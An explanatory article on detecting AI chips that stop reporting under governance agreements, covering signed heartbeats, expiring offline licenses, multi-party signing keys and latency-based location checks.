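# Detecting when governed AI chips stop reporting: heartbeats, expiring licenses and offline checks

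## What a check-in from an AI chip shows, and what silence can mean

AI chips are processors built for training and running large AI models, such as Nvidia's H100. Developers need many thousands of them for the largest models, and only a handful of companies make them, so several groups of researchers have proposed that states wishing to limit AI development should agree to monitor the chips. In some of these proposals, the chips report to a verifier, which receives and judges their messages and could be a treaty body, a rival state or a national regulator. The simplest report is a heartbeat, a signed message that a chip must send, or answer, on a fixed schedule. A chip that leaves monitoring stops producing heartbeats, so silence is some evidence that a chip has left. But chips that are still being monitored also go silent when a cable breaks or a technician switches off a rack, and people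 who work on the problem disagree about how much a verifier should infer from silence.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the enforcement of an AI agreement into finding hidden chips, bringing new chips under control, and preventing escape by chips already under control. Heartbeats serve to prevent escape, or at least reveal it. So far, these are all proposals. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judge that states could not verify rules on data center computation today but could after about five years of serious effort. The Chip Security Act, a narrower US bill against chip smuggling that was still before Congress in November 2026, would require companies to track chips through inspections, company statements or signals from the chips. The US chip industry's trade association called such tracking "potentially infeasible",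 while a cosponsor of the bill said Nvidia had told him privately that it could be done (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026).

### A data center stops answering

Suppose two rival states have agreed to limit large training runs. One has declared a data center with 10,000 AI chips, and each chip answers the verifier once an hour. One night all 10,000 stop answering. At least seven things could have happened.

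| Cause | What the chips are probably doing | What would help to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Power cut | Nothing | A fall in the site's electricity use |
| Cable cut | Working as before | A fault report from the network operator |
| Attack on the verifier's server | Working as before | The verifier's own logs; silence from other sites |
| Maintenance | Some or all are off | Notice from the operator beforehand |
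| Deliberate disconnection | Working, perhaps on a forbidden training run | Steady electricity use; an inspection |
| Theft | Sitting in a truck, later working elsewhere | A count of the chips on site |
| Seizure by the host government | Whatever the government wants | Refusal to admit inspectors |

The verifier cannot tell these causes apart from the silence of one site alone. Checking other sites can help identify an attack that takes down the verifier's server, because that should silence every site at once. But an attacker who blocks messages from only one data center looks the same to the verifier as a broken cable. The pattern within the site gives a weaker hint. Forty chips dropping out over an afternoon suggest repairs or a small theft, whereas 10,000 in the same minute suggest a shared cause such as the power supply, the network or an order from above. An operator who plans to disconnect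 can imitate either pattern, and the verifier cannot tell whether a cable was cut by a careless digger or by the operator.

Computer scientists knew of this ambiguity long before it came up for AI chips. *PADS* (2018), a protocol for checking large groups of small networked devices, notes that an honest device may not reply because it is busy, idle or out of range, while a compromised one may stay silent to escape detection. It therefore labels an unreachable device "Unknown" and reserves "Compromised" for a device that replies but has the wrong software.

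### One heartbeat, step by step

Before its first heartbeat, a chip needs an identity that nobody can copy. A serial number isn't enough, because anyone who reads it can repeat it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests securing the identity with a private key or with a physical unclonable function, a circuit whose small manufacturing differences make each chip respond in its own way. The secret key inside the chip is called its device key. A chip registry stores the matching public key, which anyone can use to check the chip's signatures but not to forge them. Along with an identifier for each chip, the registry might list the buyer and the place of deployment, as *Location Verification for AI Chips* from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, proposes.

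The exchange itself is short:

1. The verifier picks a nonce, a random number that it will use only once, notes the time and sends the nonce to the chip.
2. The chip signs the nonce with its device key. It can sign other data along with it, such as a measurement of its firmware.
3. The answer travels back over the network.
4. The verifier looks up the chip's public key in the registry. It checks that the signature fits the key, that the nonce is the one it sent, and that the answer arrived before the deadline.

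If *r* is the nonce and *m* is any other data, the chip returns *s* = Sign(device key, *r* + *m*), where + means "followed by". The verifier accepts the response if Verify(public key, *r* + *m*, *s*) is true and no more than the permitted time has passed since it sent *r*.

The nonce prevents replay. Without it, an owner could record a month of healthy answers, ship the chips elsewhere and play the recording back. A survey of protocols for checking groups of devices, *On the Design and Security of Collective Remote Attestation Protocols* (2024), lists counters and timestamps as alternatives, though timestamps work only if both sides have synchronized clocks. Tschofenig, Brockhaus and colleagues (2026) note in a draft internet standard, *Freshness for Remote Attestation in Certificate Management Protocols*, that nonces remain the common choice. In some designs the chip sends heartbeats on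 a schedule set by its own clock, without waiting for a request. This cuts traffic and leaves an attacker no requests to forge, but the verifier has to trust the chip's clock, because someone who can set it forward can generate future heartbeats in advance.

An attestation is a chip's signed statement about its identity, firmware or state, and current Nvidia chips can already produce one. A developer's forum post, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, lists the steps for the Hopper generation, which includes the H100: generate a nonce, request a signed report, fetch the chip's certificate, validate it, check the signature, then compare the driver and firmware measurements with reference values. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, which documents the results, includes a true-or-false field for whether the nonce in the report matches the one sent. The check runs only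 when somebody requests it, not on a schedule, so no alarm goes off if nobody asks.

The exchange can also fail on the verifier's side. Intel runs an attestation service that passes evidence from Nvidia chips to a checking service at Nvidia. According to Intel's documentation, Intel's service returns no token if Nvidia's service times out or goes down, and the nonce may expire after a long delay. The verifier could therefore have no valid answer even when the chip and the network are working properly.

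### What a good answer leaves open

A valid answer proves only that something holding the device key signed this nonce after the verifier sent it. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* distinguishes three things a regulator may want to verify: where a chip is, who is using it, and what for. A heartbeat alone verifies none of these. The signature doesn't show which country the chip is in, although the verifier can put an upper limit on the chip's distance by timing the reply. The signature also doesn't show whether the chip is idle or halfway through a forbidden training run.

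The answer also doesn't prove that the key is still in the chip. If an owner can read the device key and load it onto another chip, that chip can answer while the original works somewhere else, as O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*. Giving every chip its own key limits the damage, because the owner of 10,000 chips must then extract 10,000 keys to do this with all of them. By contrast, the 2024 survey describes a protocol in which all devices share the same two keys, so anyone who breaks open one device can impersonate the entire network.

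IAPS distinguishes between blocking a chip's reports and faking them. Silence can reveal only blocking, because a successful forger keeps sending reports that look normal. Faking is much harder, however, because it requires the key. *Scalable Attestation Resilient to Physical Attacks for Embedded Devices in Mesh Networks* (Kohnhäuser and Gabmeyer, 2017) acknowledges that nobody can stop a physically present attacker from jamming signals or cutting wires, but notes that doing so does not help the attacker forge a healthy state. A report is therefore much stronger evidence that a chip is healthy than silence is that someone has tampered with it.

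### The argument for suspecting a silent device

The idea that silence suggests tampering comes from research on networks of cheap devices, such as sensors, left where a stranger can pick one up. To extract a device's secrets, an attacker has to take it offline, open it and probe its circuits, which according to Kohnhäuser and Gabmeyer typically takes hours to weeks in a specialized laboratory. The designer therefore estimates the shortest time in which an attack could succeed and has the devices send heartbeats at shorter intervals. If a device is missing for longer than the estimated time, the verifier presumes that someone has tampered with it. *ESAU* (2026) describes an early protocol of this kind, DARPA, in which each device exchanges heartbeats with its neighbors, which report it to the verifier if it misses the deadline.

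A gap therefore stays suspicious even after a device starts answering again, because someone may have stolen its secrets in the meantime. Kohnhäuser and Gabmeyer's protocol accounts for this by locking a device out of all later rounds if it misses one. Each heartbeat carries a new group secret, which a device can obtain only by presenting the previous one.

The paper also describes an earlier design in which a rule like this was too strict. One failed transmission was enough to make a healthy device count as compromised, and because the design reported only on the network as a whole, that one mistake made the whole network count as compromised. A treaty body would repeat the error if it declared a data center in breach because one chip in 10,000 had missed one heartbeat.

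The argument applies only partly to AI chips. It fits an owner who takes chips away to extract their keys. It fits less well if the chips keep working without a connection, because the owner can then disconnect them and start training without opening them. In that case, the relevant time is how long the training takes.

### What the verifier, or the chip, does next

Silence can have three kinds of consequence. The verifier can record it and compare it with other evidence, it can trigger an inspection, or it can cause the chip to stop working. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), draws a similar line between "verification", in which a chip's user makes claims that another party can check, and "operating licenses", which enforce a rule by making the chip's functioning depend on a key that someone must periodically renew. CNAS suggests that such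 licenses could be used when a user refuses a legally required check. As an intermediate step, IAPS suggests that a regulator could slow the connections between chips until the owner provides an explanation. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) provides for mechanisms that would let its executive council disable chips remotely if it cannot verify compliance, although a remote command cannot reach a disconnected chip.

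A chip fails closed if it stops running when it misses a check, and fails open if it keeps running. If the chips in the data center above fail closed, someone who carelessly cuts the site's connection while digging can shut down every lawful service there. If they fail open, a government that has disconnected the site on purpose keeps 10,000 working chips while the verifier is still phoning to find out what happened. Informing and inspecting are compatible with either setting.

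Few designers would want the verifier or the chip to react to the first missed heartbeat. The grace period is the time allowed after a missed check before either one reacts. A longer grace period means fewer false alarms, which are alarms set off by a chip or site that has broken no rule. It also means a longer detection delay, the time between a chip leaving monitoring and the verifier's alarm. Suppose heartbeats are due every hour and the grace period is 24 hours. The alarm comes about 24 hours after a chip leaves if it leaves just before a heartbeat is due, and about 25 hours after if it leaves just after answering one. If a broken cable takes 30 hours to repair, this rule gives a false alarm. A 72-hour grace period avoids it, but gives two more days to anyone attempting a breakout, which means taking chips out of monitoring and finishing forbidden work before others can respond.

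### Who is on the other end

How a verifier should interpret silence depends on who owns the chips and what they fear. CNAS distinguishes three types of settings in which such mechanisms must work, and both IAPS and O'Gara and colleagues have adopted its terms.

In a minimally adversarial setting, the owner spends little on evasion and strongly wants to avoid being caught evading. IAPS gives the example of an American technology company under domestic regulation. Such an owner will often report an outage before the verifier notices it, and most missed check-ins will have innocent causes.

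A covertly adversarial owner, such as a shell company that buys chips for someone else, will spend substantial sums but wants to stay hidden. This owner fears unexplained silence most, so a heartbeat is a real deterrent. The same fear pushes the owner to use a stolen key or to give a good excuse for going silent, such as a maintenance notice filed on time.

An openly adversarial owner spends heavily and doesn't care about being discovered. IAPS puts rogue states in this class, along with the harder cases of treaty verification. Silence from such an owner may well be easy to interpret, but detection won't deter it, so the alarm's value depends entirely on what other states can do in the time that remains. The host government in the example could also change class, acting as a covert adversary for years and becoming an open one when it pulls the cable.

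There are four views on how to deal with these difficulties. The first is that chips should stop by themselves when a license runs out because, as Petrie (2025) argues in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, no "off" signal can reliably reach a shielded chip in an unknown place. The second is that chips should keep running and silence should be grounds for an investigation. This is close to the position of CSET, a Georgetown University research center that favors timed pings backed by a small number of physical inspections. The third is that inspectors and cameras should be on site, so that less depends on what a chip reports. Of the eight proposed agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven include on-site inspectors and only three include offline licensing, in which a chip stops unless someone supplies it with a fresh license. The fourth is that nobody should make chips depend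 on an outside authority, since whoever can withhold permission, or block its delivery, can switch off another country's computers.

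## The case for chips that stop when their license runs out

Supporters of offline licensing want to make it less important to find out why a data center has stopped reporting. Each license covers a limited amount of work or time, and the chip stops when the license runs out, so the owner can't gain running time by prolonging the verifier's investigation.

Two reports from January 2024 set out the idea in general terms, one by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers for CNAS and the other by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND. Both were mainly about export controls. James Petrie then worked out two detailed designs, one that existing chips might run after an update and one that needs new chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to treaties. Its proposed "Compute Pause Button" includes offline licensing, which would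 let states halt large training runs by declining to renew licenses.

### Why the chip needs an "on" signal

No "off" signal can reliably reach a hidden, shielded chip, so Petrie proposes chips that need regular permission to keep running. A thief who blocks all messages to such a chip also blocks that permission, and the chip shuts down. Engineers call this a dead man's switch, after the handle that a train driver has to keep holding.

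CNAS would put the switch in a dedicated "security module" on every high-performance data center chip. The module would block the chip from operating unless its license and firmware (the low-level software built into a device) were up to date. The firmware condition would force owners to install security fixes.

Bill Foster, a physicist and member of the US House of Representatives, wants owners of AI chips to need fresh permission from time to time to keep using them. In a talk titled *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*, he says that Nvidia inspected a data center in Singapore and found everything in order, but when the inspectors returned a week or two later, the building was empty. He had just introduced a bipartisan bill that would require chips to prove their location, which could reveal such a disappearance but would not stop anyone from using the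 chips. "You could still have the scenario where the whole data center disappears," he says. On renewable permission, his bill only asks for a study.

Foster also values renewals as a regular point of contact. If a powerful company stops filing required reports about its chips, the licensing authority can raise the matter at the next renewal.

However, the authority can't tell from licensing alone that anything is wrong. A smuggler can send renewal requests through the company that originally bought the chips, and the authority will probably grant a proper request from a known owner. Al Ramiah and colleagues would deny renewal to a chip that has moved to a prohibited country, but the authority first has to learn of the move from inspections, location checks or some other source. It can then stop the chip by refusing renewal, even if it can't reach the chip.

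### A license for 10^15 clock cycles

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) proposes the simpler of the two designs. Petrie wanted chip companies to be able to deploy it within a year, if possible as a firmware update to chips they had already sold.

The license is a small file with three entries: the ID of the chip it is for, an ID for the license itself, and a number of clock cycles, which are the ticks of the chip's internal clock. A regulator signs the file with its private key. The chip's firmware contains the matching public key, so the chip can check the signature without contacting anyone. The process then runs as follows:

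1. When the chip starts, it checks that its firmware carries the manufacturer's signature. It then looks for a license in memory that keeps its contents without power.
2. It tests the license. The chip ID must match its own, the license ID must be higher than that of any license it has used before, the allowance must be reasonable (not negative, for example), and the signature must fit the regulator's public key.
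3. If no license passes, the chip reports that it has none and does no computing until it gets one.
4. If a license passes, the chip permanently records its ID as used and adds the allowance to a meter. The owner can now use the chip normally.
5. The meter counts down with each clock cycle. At zero the chip halts and looks for another license.

Each test in step 2 blocks a different way of cheating. Without the chip ID, an owner could buy one license and copy it to 10,000 chips. Without the rule about license IDs, the owner could keep reloading the same license forever. Without the signature, anyone could forge a license.

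Petrie's example license allows 10^15 cycles. A chip running at 1.7 GHz completes 1.7 × 10^9 cycles a second, so the license lasts

10^15 / (1.7 × 10^9) ≈ 588,000 seconds ≈ 6.8 days.

A data center with 10,000 chips in constant use would need nearly 1,500 such licenses a day. If the owner slowed the chips to 1 GHz, each license would last 11.6 days, because the meter counts clock cycles rather than days. Petrie chose cycles because they roughly track how long a chip has been in use and because every AI chip can count them. A chip also likely has several clocks, and comparing them could expose tampering with one.

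Step 4 is hard because the record of used licenses has to sit in memory that the owner can't rewrite. Petrie suggests tiny fuses, which a chip can burn but never restore. Chips already use such memory for rollback protection, which prevents an owner from reinstalling old firmware that lacks the license check. But he estimates that only tens or hundreds of bits may be free. If a chip has 100 spare fuses and burns one per license, licenses of 6.8 days would use them all up in less than two years. Petrie's solution is to make each license larger. For chips without secure memory, he proposes that the chip generate a request containing random data each time it starts, and that the regulator sign the request.

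A chip could slow down instead of stopping when its license runs out. The RAND team proposed cutting an unlicensed chip to 1% of its normal performance, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). Our 10,000-chip data center would then have the computing power of 100 chips. Gentler limits are also possible, and *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) describes simulated circuits that cut performance by up to 80% by restricting a chip's use of its own memory.

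Petrie thought a first version of the firmware would take about three months and a sturdier one about six. He thought the job was probably simpler than restricting cryptocurrency mining, which Nvidia did on some of its chips in 2021, because a license check doesn't need to recognize what the chip is working on. Nvidia's public documentation also suggests that the H100 has the most important security features the design requires.

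This faster approach gives weaker protection. Petrie acknowledges that an attacker with physical access might defeat the check, though perhaps only with expensive equipment and not reliably on thousands of chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues rate the firmware version's tamper resistance as low. Software flaws are also a danger, because an owner who finds one in an official firmware release can keep chips on that release indefinitely. Foster found Nvidia's public documents unclear on whether a debug mode can bypass the firmware check, and he says exported chips must not have a debug mode that can.

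### Thousands of locks on one chip

Petrie's 2025 design moves the check from firmware into thousands of small "security blocks" scattered among the chip's ordinary circuits. Each block does its own check and controls one simple but essential function, such as part of the addition logic or a switch that routes data left or right. If enough blocks stop performing their functions, the chip's results become useless.

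Every block has its own allowance and works independently:

1. When the chip powers on, the block's allowance is zero and the logic it controls does not work.
2. The block generates a 128-bit nonce from random electrical noise. The chip collects the nonces from all its blocks and sends them out, probably through the owner, to the authority.
3. The authority signs each nonce with its private key and returns the signatures, which serve as the licenses.
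4. Each block checks its signature against a public key that is part of the circuit itself. If the signature is valid, the block increases its allowance by a set amount.
5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the logic stops again.

A chip needs a secret device key to sign heartbeats, whereas a security block only checks signatures, so it needs just a public key and holds no secret that could leak.

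The blocks take up little space. Engineers have built circuits that check this kind of signature with fewer than 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate, that is fewer than 36,000 transistors, and Petrie allows 40,000 for the whole block. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

An old license would work again only if a block happened to repeat a nonce. To show how unlikely this is, Petrie counts all the licenses that an authority might issue in five years to a million chips, with two licenses per block per day:

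10^4 blocks × 10^6 chips × 2 per day × 1,825 days ≈ 36 × 10^12.

His paper gives 10^3 blocks per chip, but its total of 36 × 10^12 requires 10^4. The error makes no practical difference because, with 2^128 (about 3.4 × 10^38) possible nonces, the chance that a new one matches any earlier one is about 1 in 10^25.

By the same figures, the authority would sign 20 billion nonces a day, or about 230,000 a second. Computers can manage that, but the signing keys would have to be in use around the clock and could not be kept in a safe between monthly ceremonies. A chip with 10,000 blocks would also have to send out 160 kilobytes of nonces at each renewal. Petrie's estimate of about 10 kilobytes is closer to what 1,000 blocks would need.

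Petrie argues that repeating the blocks across a chip reverses the usual advantage of attackers over defenders. An attacker normally needs to succeed only once, but here would have to disable most of the blocks on a chip without damaging the working circuits next to them, and then do the same to thousands of other chips. Ansari sees a weakness in this arrangement because the blocks are spread across the chip and exposed, with no single tamper-proof boundary around them. The main alternative is one guard processor in a sealed enclosure, which is easier to protect physically but creates a single point of failure.

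A flaw in the signature mathematics would be more serious, since it could defeat every block at once. Petrie therefore suggests mixing several kinds of block, including some that use no cryptography. Such a block would share 10,000 secret bits with the authority. Each nonce would specify 50 of them, and a valid license would have to contain the right values. After 100 monthly licenses, an eavesdropper might know half the bits and have to guess about 25 in each new license. That would take about 34 million (2^25) attempts, or about a year if the block accepted one guess a second.

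This design is aimed mainly at a secret project with about a billion dollars and no state backing. Petrie treats a government that openly tries to unlock its chips as a more ambitious case, since it may have helped make the chips or know of unpublished weaknesses in the cryptography. Such a government is the most important adversary in a treaty between rival powers. The design could still slow it down, but the published evidence doesn't show by how much.

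### What survives when someone pulls the plug

If thieves switched off the 10,000 chips and installed them in another country, the result would depend heavily on which design the chips used.

| Design | Current license after the move | Licenses stored in advance | How long the stolen chips can run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrie's 2024 firmware | Lost | Still valid for the same chip | Until the stored licenses run out |
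| Petrie's 2025 security blocks, with random nonces | Lost | Useless | Not at all |
| Foster's six-month license, checked at startup | Still valid | Not part of his proposal | Up to six months, or longer if they never restart |

In the 2024 design, the meter loses its reading when the power goes off, and the chip has already recorded the license as used. Unused licenses survive a power loss because the chip keeps them in permanent memory, and the owner may have copies elsewhere. If the thieves also took ten unused licenses for each chip, they could run all the stolen chips for another 68 days.

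The 2025 design closes this gap because a block starts with no allowance and generates a new nonce, so a license issued for the previous nonce no longer works. One of Petrie's variants is an exception. To avoid relying on a random number generator, it builds the nonce from the block's ID and a permanent count of the licenses the block has used. That count doesn't change during the move, so a license that the owner had received but not yet loaded should still work afterward.

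Foster's version helps least in the scenario he uses to argue for it. If a chip checks the date when it starts, its six-month license will still be valid in the new country. If the data center vanished a week after renewal, the thieves could use the chips for nearly six months. They might have longer if the chips check only at startup, because a chip that stays on never checks again. Shorter licenses and repeated checks while the chip is running would both help.

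Wiping the allowance at power-off also inconveniences honest owners. With the 2024 design, a restart at a random moment wastes half a license on average, or 3.4 days of permitted use, although a chip with a spare license can resume at once. With the 2025 design, a power cut would leave every chip in the building unable to work until it received fresh signatures.

Resetting the allowance also does nothing against a government that seizes a data center and leaves the chips where they are. If the government cuts the network cable but keeps the power on, the chips continue until their allowance runs out. The license then limits how much they can do, depending on its size and on how many other licenses the owner has saved.

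### Counting work, counting time and saving licenses up

Both of Petrie's designs count work, while Foster's counts time. O'Gara and colleagues list other quantities that the RAND team considered, including energy use, arithmetic operations and the volume of data moving in and out of memory. Modern AI chips already record many of these, but their counters exist to help programmers find faults, and users can reset them. A license would need meters that the owner can't change. None of the listed quantities distinguishes training from other uses, either. Heavy traffic between chips, for example, can come from training a model across many chips or from running a finished one.

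The drawback of counting work is that an owner can save licenses for later. Suppose the authority sends every chip in the data center one license of 10^15 cycles a week, and the owner leaves 5,000 of the chips switched off for 20 weeks. Each of those chips then has 20 unused licenses. If the authority suspects a breach and stops issuing licenses, the owner can still run those 5,000 chips for 136 days.

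To prevent such stockpiling, Petrie proposes that before the authority issues another license, the chip must sign a statement showing which licenses it has already used. If the authority allows each chip only one unused license at a time, a chip can run for at most 13.6 days after a cutoff, the length of a full current license plus the spare. Petrie ranks this feature as only of medium importance, which seems too low for a treaty meant to prevent a breakout. The requirement does bring back a weakness that licenses otherwise avoid, because the statement is only as trustworthy as the device key that signs it. A compliant chip that restarts twice in one day will also use up both its licenses and have to wait for another.

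Under the 2025 design, owners can't usefully store licenses on a disk, at least if the nonces are random. But each new license adds to a block's allowance, and an idle block uses none of it, so an owner could build up a large allowance on chips that are switched on but idle, unless the authority limits how often it signs licenses. Unplugging the chips would erase that allowance.

A license with an expiry date solves the problem more directly, because most weekly licenses saved over 20 weeks would have expired by the end of that time. The chip would need a clock that keeps correct time even when unplugged, which requires a protected battery or another power source. The clock would also have to resist attempts to slow it by changing the temperature or interfering with the power supply. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that sensors could detect such interference and the chip could then delete its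 keys. Foster believes that Nvidia's modules already contain a suitable timer.

A license could combine the two approaches by permitting 10^15 cycles and setting a date after which the chip will no longer accept it. The authority would then limit both the amount of work and how long an owner could save up unused cycles. For an agreement about training runs, this combination looks better than either limit alone, provided someone can build the clock it requires.

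### If the signing keys are stolen or destroyed

All these designs depend on the private key the authority uses to sign licenses. *Resourced Authority* (2026), which applies compute licenses to the governance of AI agents, treats the holder of that key as the real governing authority, regardless of the official rules. A thief who copied the key could issue unlimited licenses for any chip that accepts its signature. The authority might notice that some chips had stopped requesting renewals, but by then those chips could already be running on the thief's licenses.

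The usual protection is to require several parties to sign. Petrie mentions a rule requiring two-thirds of the approved regulators to agree. Foster suggests giving one key to each of six countries that control important parts of the chip supply chain and letting any four of them issue a license. He points out that this would still work if one of the governments became untrustworthy, or if a war ended Taiwan's government.

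Requiring more signatures makes licenses harder to forge with stolen keys, but it also means that fewer lost keys can halt licensing. If there are *n* keys and a license needs *k* signatures, a thief must steal *k* keys, but licensing stops for everyone if *n* − *k* + 1 keys are lost. In Foster's example, a thief needs four keys, and losing three stops licensing. If five signatures were required, a thief would need five keys, but losing two would stop every chip. The same formula gives the number of governments that could block renewals by refusing to sign. Ansari found no prototype of multi-country approval for training runs and lists the unresponsive signatory as one of its main unsolved problems.

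Petrie would also use different keys for different batches of chips, so that one theft exposes only some of the chips. To guard against the keys being destroyed, he recommends encrypted backups in several distant places, and special-purpose devices that store keys and sign with them. Every backup gives a thief another target, so every site needs good encryption and physical security.

The two designs differ in how well they could recover from the loss or theft of the authority's private key. In the 2024 version, the matching public key is part of the firmware. If the private key were destroyed, the manufacturer could probably issue firmware with a new public key, and honest owners would install it to get their chips working again. Theft would be harder to fix, because an owner using forged licenses has a strong reason to refuse the update. The 2024 design also depends on the manufacturer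 keeping its signing key secret. Someone who stole that key, or bribed an employee to misuse it, could sign firmware that has no license check.

The 2025 design doesn't have this second weakness, since its blocks don't rely on anything outside themselves. But their public keys are built permanently into the circuit. If all copies of the matching private keys were lost, the chips would never work again, and if a thief obtained enough of the keys, nobody could make the existing chips reject the forged licenses. The design's resistance to tampering therefore makes a mistake by the authority much more serious.

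### What exists and what is only on paper

Parts of the technology are already in commercial use. The H100 checks the signature on its firmware and has protection against reinstalling older versions. Through Intel On Demand, customers buy licenses to unlock features of certain Intel processors. These products show that a chip can make some of its functions depend on a signed file. They weren't designed to resist a government that owns the chips and has them in its own laboratory, and CNAS warned in 2024 that the existing technology would need hardening before anyone relied on it against such opponents.

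The rest was still unbuilt in the most recent assessments. In April 2026, two years after Petrie published the firmware design, Ansari classed secure metering and hardware off-switches as "requires R&D", meaning technically plausible but without working prototypes. In July, Ma and Forzani tested their throttling circuits only in a simulator, on a model of Nvidia's older A100 chip. Petrie's one-year timetable had assumed that chip companies would take up the work.

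Petrie argues that companies might do so if licensing allowed them to sell to customers whom export rules would otherwise exclude. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* also lists offline licensing among the features that could help a chip qualify for export. CNAS proposes starting with firmware licenses on chips bound for countries with a high risk of smuggling. Hardware that shows visible signs of tampering would come next, which is useful if inspectors visit occasionally, and hardware that prevents tampering altogether would come later. CNAS estimates that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to achieve adequate hardware security. Ansari cites another four years for the chips to become sufficiently widespread, for a total of five and a half to eight years from the start of serious work.

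Until then, the older chips would remain a large gap. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that governing only new chips is still useful, because the ungoverned share of computing power will shrink as they spread. That is reasonable for a regulator who wants gradually better control over an industry, but less reassuring for a state worried about a breakout, because its rival may already own enough older chips for the forbidden training run. A firmware update could cover some of these chips, and each chip could provide a signed statement proving that the update was installed. But owners would have to install it, and a government planning to cheat would not declare all of its chips.

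## The case for letting silence start an investigation

An expired license stops a chip whether or not its owner has done anything wrong. Supporters of investigation would leave the chip running. When a chip misses a check, the verifier would ask the operator why, compare the answer with its other information and send an inspector if it still had doubts. If someone had accidentally cut the data center's cable, the operator would only have to take a phone call and perhaps host a visit. But an owner who had broken the rules could keep using the chips until inspectors arrived, and even afterward if the inspectors had no power to seize the chips.

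Most people who hold this view came to it through export controls, where the verifier is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that polices chip exports. Tao Burga of the think tank Institute for Progress told AI Frontiers that BIS has no reliable way of knowing where chips end up after the first export (*Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*). Nvidia doesn't fully know either. When congressional investigators asked its general counsel, Tim Teter, on December 2, 2026 whether the company knew the location of every export-controlled chip it had sold, he answered, "Every one? No" (Bardella 2026, *Nvidia's Top Lawyer Just Handed Congress a Roadmap*).

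Losses to smuggling are probably large. *The Chip Security Act*, a defense of the bill by the advocacy group CAIS Action Fund, cites an estimate that smugglers moved 140,000 chips worth $5–7 billion to China in 2024. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who once said there was no evidence of any diversion, has now admitted to Congress that some of the company's chips ended up in China. An agency with few inspectors and thousands of possible sites has to choose where to look first, so an unexplained silence is useful even if most silences have innocent causes.

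### What counts as a lead

Brass and Aarne of IAPS list several kinds of chip behavior that should attract a regulator's attention. A chip may never have reported, or it may have stopped reporting. It may report an impossible location, such as the middle of the Pacific. Its response time may also become noticeably longer or shorter, which suggests that someone has moved it. A change in the data center's network connection could have the same effect, so they treat a changed response time only as a reason to investigate further.

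They accept that chips may sometimes need to be disabled. Aarne also co-wrote the CNAS report on operating licenses, and IAPS lists disabling a chip as one response when nobody can verify its location. In a later implementation plan, IAPS adds that regulators should use such penalties only after thoroughly testing the accuracy and security of the location checks. That seems the right order, because an inspector who finds 10,000 chips still running behind a broken router learns something about the error rate without interrupting anyone's work.

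Chips that never report are harder to deal with than chips that stop reporting. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, most smuggling happens in transit, often through shell companies that buy the chips legally in a third country and then vanish. A chip diverted this way has never sent a heartbeat, so the verifier has no interruption to detect. The verifier will notice the chip's absence only if the chip registry records the sale and sets a deadline for the first check-in. The registry also has to stay current with resales, or the verifier will know that a chip is missing but not whom to ask about it.

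Honest owners need a way to explain in advance why a chip will go silent. The IAPS plan would have them report events such as resale and decommissioning, so that the verifier knows which chips should be offline. A silent chip is then more suspicious if its owner filed no such report, although a smuggler can file a false one.

### Timing the reply

A plain heartbeat shows that something holding the device key is switched on and connected. To learn roughly where it is, the verifier can time the answer. Light travels through glass fiber at about 200 km per millisecond, and no message can move through the cable any faster. Therefore

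D = T × 200 km,

where *T* is the one-way travel time in milliseconds and *D* is the greatest possible distance between the chip and the server that sent the ping. If *T* is 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 2,000 km away. The server can measure only the round trip, so it takes half of that: 20 milliseconds there and back gives a *T* of 10. The limit holds even if the message travels faster in one direction than in the other, because neither leg can beat light in the fiber.

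Any delay makes the chip look farther away than it is, including the time the chip takes to sign the nonce. Each extra millisecond adds 100 km to the limit. An owner can easily add delay, such as by sending the reply through a proxy, but this only makes it harder to show that the chip is where it should be. GPS is much easier to cheat. IAPS says that someone can fake a GPS position with about $200 of equipment, and the signals may not reach the inside of a data center.

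The formula assumes that the message travels by cable. Light covers about 300 km per millisecond in air or in space, so a chip with a good enough radio or satellite link could be 3,000 km away when the formula gives 2,000 km. IAPS thinks such an attack is possible but expensive, and that investigators would probably detect it by comparing the reply with what they know of the local network.

One server can only draw a circle around itself. The IAPS plan therefore uses many landmark servers, which are computers at known locations, often rented from cloud companies. In outline, a check works like this:

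1. The chip connects to one landmark and proves its identity with a certificate that the manufacturer issued. An ordinary processor next to the chip handles the connection.
2. That landmark passes the chip's network address to other landmarks near the place where the chip is supposed to be.
3. Each landmark pings the chip repeatedly, typically 20 times, and keeps the fastest reply. Congestion can only slow a reply down, so the fastest one gives the best measurement.
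4. Each landmark converts its fastest time into a maximum distance.
5. The system works out where the resulting circles overlap. The verifier compares this region with the location in the chip registry.
6. The landmarks repeat the measurements over hours or days. The verifier flags the chip only if it sees a consistent pattern of suspicious results.

Real messages travel more slowly than light in a straight fiber, because cables bend and routers take time. In step 4, the landmarks can allow for this by first pinging one another across known distances. The results give a curve of maximum distance for each delay, set so that about 95% of the measurements fall within it. This makes the circles much smaller, but unlike circles based on the speed of light, they can miss the chip. About one measurement in twenty will put a chip outside its circle even if its owner is honest. An owner with a private,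 uncongested cable can also reply faster than the curve predicts, which makes the chip appear closer than it is.

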